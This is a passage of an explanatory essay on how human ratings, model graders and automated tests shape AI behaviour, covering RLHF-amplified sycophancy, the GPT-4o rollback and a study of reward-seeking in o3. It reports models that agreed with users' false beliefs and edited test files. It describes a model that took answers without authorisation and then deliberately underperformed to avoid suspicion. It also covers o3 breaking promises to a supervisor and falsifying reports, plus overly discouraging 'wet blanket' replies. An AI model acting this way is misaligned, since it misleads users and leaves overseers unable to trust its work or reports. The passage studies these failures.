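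The models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what an openly matched comparison was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models ranked every set of matched candidates as equal, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are little evidence of how the models treat race. The researchers also disguised some comparisons by varying the candidates' qualifications. Only 2% of answers identified these as fairness tests, and the models still showed no clear preference between groups, so recognition does not explain the absence of a gap in these tests.

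### How raters' preferences become the model's

Evidence of inherited bias is stronger for the ratings used in training. The best-studied example is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how raters' preference for agreement can produce it.

The reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and it usually predicts the raters' choices with the same formula that GRADE used for admissions:

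*P*(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Suppose that a user states a false belief and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 60% of the time. The formula fits those choices if the agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher. Training then changes how often the language model gives each answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*βr*)

Here *β* measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. If the model gave each answer half the time before training, it agrees with the user 60% of the time afterwards when *β* is 1, 88% when *β* is 5 and 98% when *β* is 10. Strong training therefore turns a modest preference among raters into near-constant agreement, much as a cutoff turned the panel's small penalty into a rule.

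The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. For example, raters might compare one agreeing answer with each of ten possible corrections. They narrowly prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections, 55% to 45%, but 95% of them prefer the tenth correction, perhaps because it is unusually clear. On average, the corrections score slightly higher than the agreeing answer, even though the agreeing answer wins nine of the ten comparisons.

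Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others.

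Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. Either way, a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with people who hold opposite views, so this bias doesn't favour one side of a debate.

### Sycophancy in released models

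The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company released it anyway because of good ratings in trials with users. Like the new reward, those trials largely measured whether people liked an answer when they read it, so they were poorly suited to finding this fault.

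Developers have since reduced sycophancy without eliminating it. Anthropic examined conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes the company's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, with higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Anthropic reports that after it added training data aimed at the problem, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and that sycophancy also fell on other subjects.

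Correcting sycophancy can go too far. In its documentation for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports a marked improvement in sycophancy but a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward only when an answer agrees with a false belief, and only by enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. This requires software that can tell agreement from tact, and a model might learn to exploit the software's mistakes.

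### Automatic graders

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model as the grader. Anthropic's 9% figure came from a model grader. Developers commonly judge such a grader by how well its ratings match human ratings.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds graders from fewer than 100 human ratings. A language model first proposes criteria for a good answer, such as clarity or completeness. The system adds suitable measures from a library of 48, then finds the weighted sum that best predicts the human ratings, so the resulting performance measure imitates human judges. Goldberg (1970) similarly used a weighted sum of test scores to predict psychologists' ratings.

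The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the grader and the people rank all the answers in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With the better of two underlying language models, tau ranged from 0.15 for suggested computer code to 0.38 for product descriptions. If there are no ties, the grader and the people agreed on which of two answers was better about 57% of the time for code and 69% for product descriptions. The graders did better than the alternatives on all five tasks, but they disagreed with people too often to be interchangeable with them.

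Ryan and colleagues also checked whether their graders' scores fell when they made an answer worse and stayed steady when they only reworded it. These tests of validity are useful because a grader that rewards a particular phrasing would do badly on them, but they would not necessarily expose a weakness that the human raters share, such as a preference for agreement over accuracy. The paper reports that one of its graders, used as a reward to improve an AI system, worked as well as a reward based on checked results. A system trained this way learns from a grader that imitates human approval, so it can pick up both the raters' errors and the grader's own.

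### How models exploit a flawed check

Checking results automatically avoids raters' preferences, but it rewards the right behavior only if passing the check requires doing the task. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts any list and tests it on five lists. A program that stores the five sorted lists will pass. If 2 of a model's first 100 attempts sort correctly and 1 uses stored answers, training rewards all three equally, so a third of the rewarded attempts are cheating. Storing answers may become common faster than sorting does if it also works on many other tasks.

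*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on programming tasks with rewards for passing tests. Both models learned to edit the files that contained the tests. The study also describes an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

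A model might learn one trick that its grader rewards, or it might learn a more general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what the developers want.

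### The experiment on reward-seeking

To separate the two, the researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes code in the style it learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

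The documents need to state both the grader's preference and the users'. If they mentioned only the grader's, a helpful model might assume that users wanted the same thing and change its code to help them rather than to please the grader. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but it worked less well for a model trained to please users.

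They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not just become more responsive to anything they read.

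Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
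| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from any of the documents, so the invented preference for finishing the task didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report.

Redwood's test-editing models also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the original models did. On one choice of coding style, those preferences shifted one model's choices by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33, and the other's by 15, up from 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that these models had learned more than one specific behavior.

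The o3 result comes from one training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Training a model on invented documents might also change it in unintended ways, although those changes would have to be larger in later versions to explain the trend. The experiment doesn't show how often the released o3, which did have safety training, would break a promise. But the experiment is good evidence that training on rewards can make a model depend more on what it has learned about its grader.

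### Differences from a biased performance measure

A flawed check resembles the cost label in the health software, because both train a system on a measure that differs from what the developer cares about. But the health software's predictions did not alter the bills it learned from. A language model in training produces the work that is graded, so it can raise its score by changing the work to suit the grader. In the panel example, the supervisors' errors did not depend on the model either. But if employees used an AI system to write their progress reports, and training rewarded the system for high ratings, it could learn what impresses supervisors. The ratings might then rise while the employees' work stayed the same, which would make the ratings a worse measure of that work.

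The remedies also differ. For the health software, a better label led to a fairer selection of patients. A better check would also help a reward-seeking model, but the model may learn to satisfy the check without adopting the aim behind it. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only that result could not know that the same model would break the promise 87% of the time when given different information about its grader.
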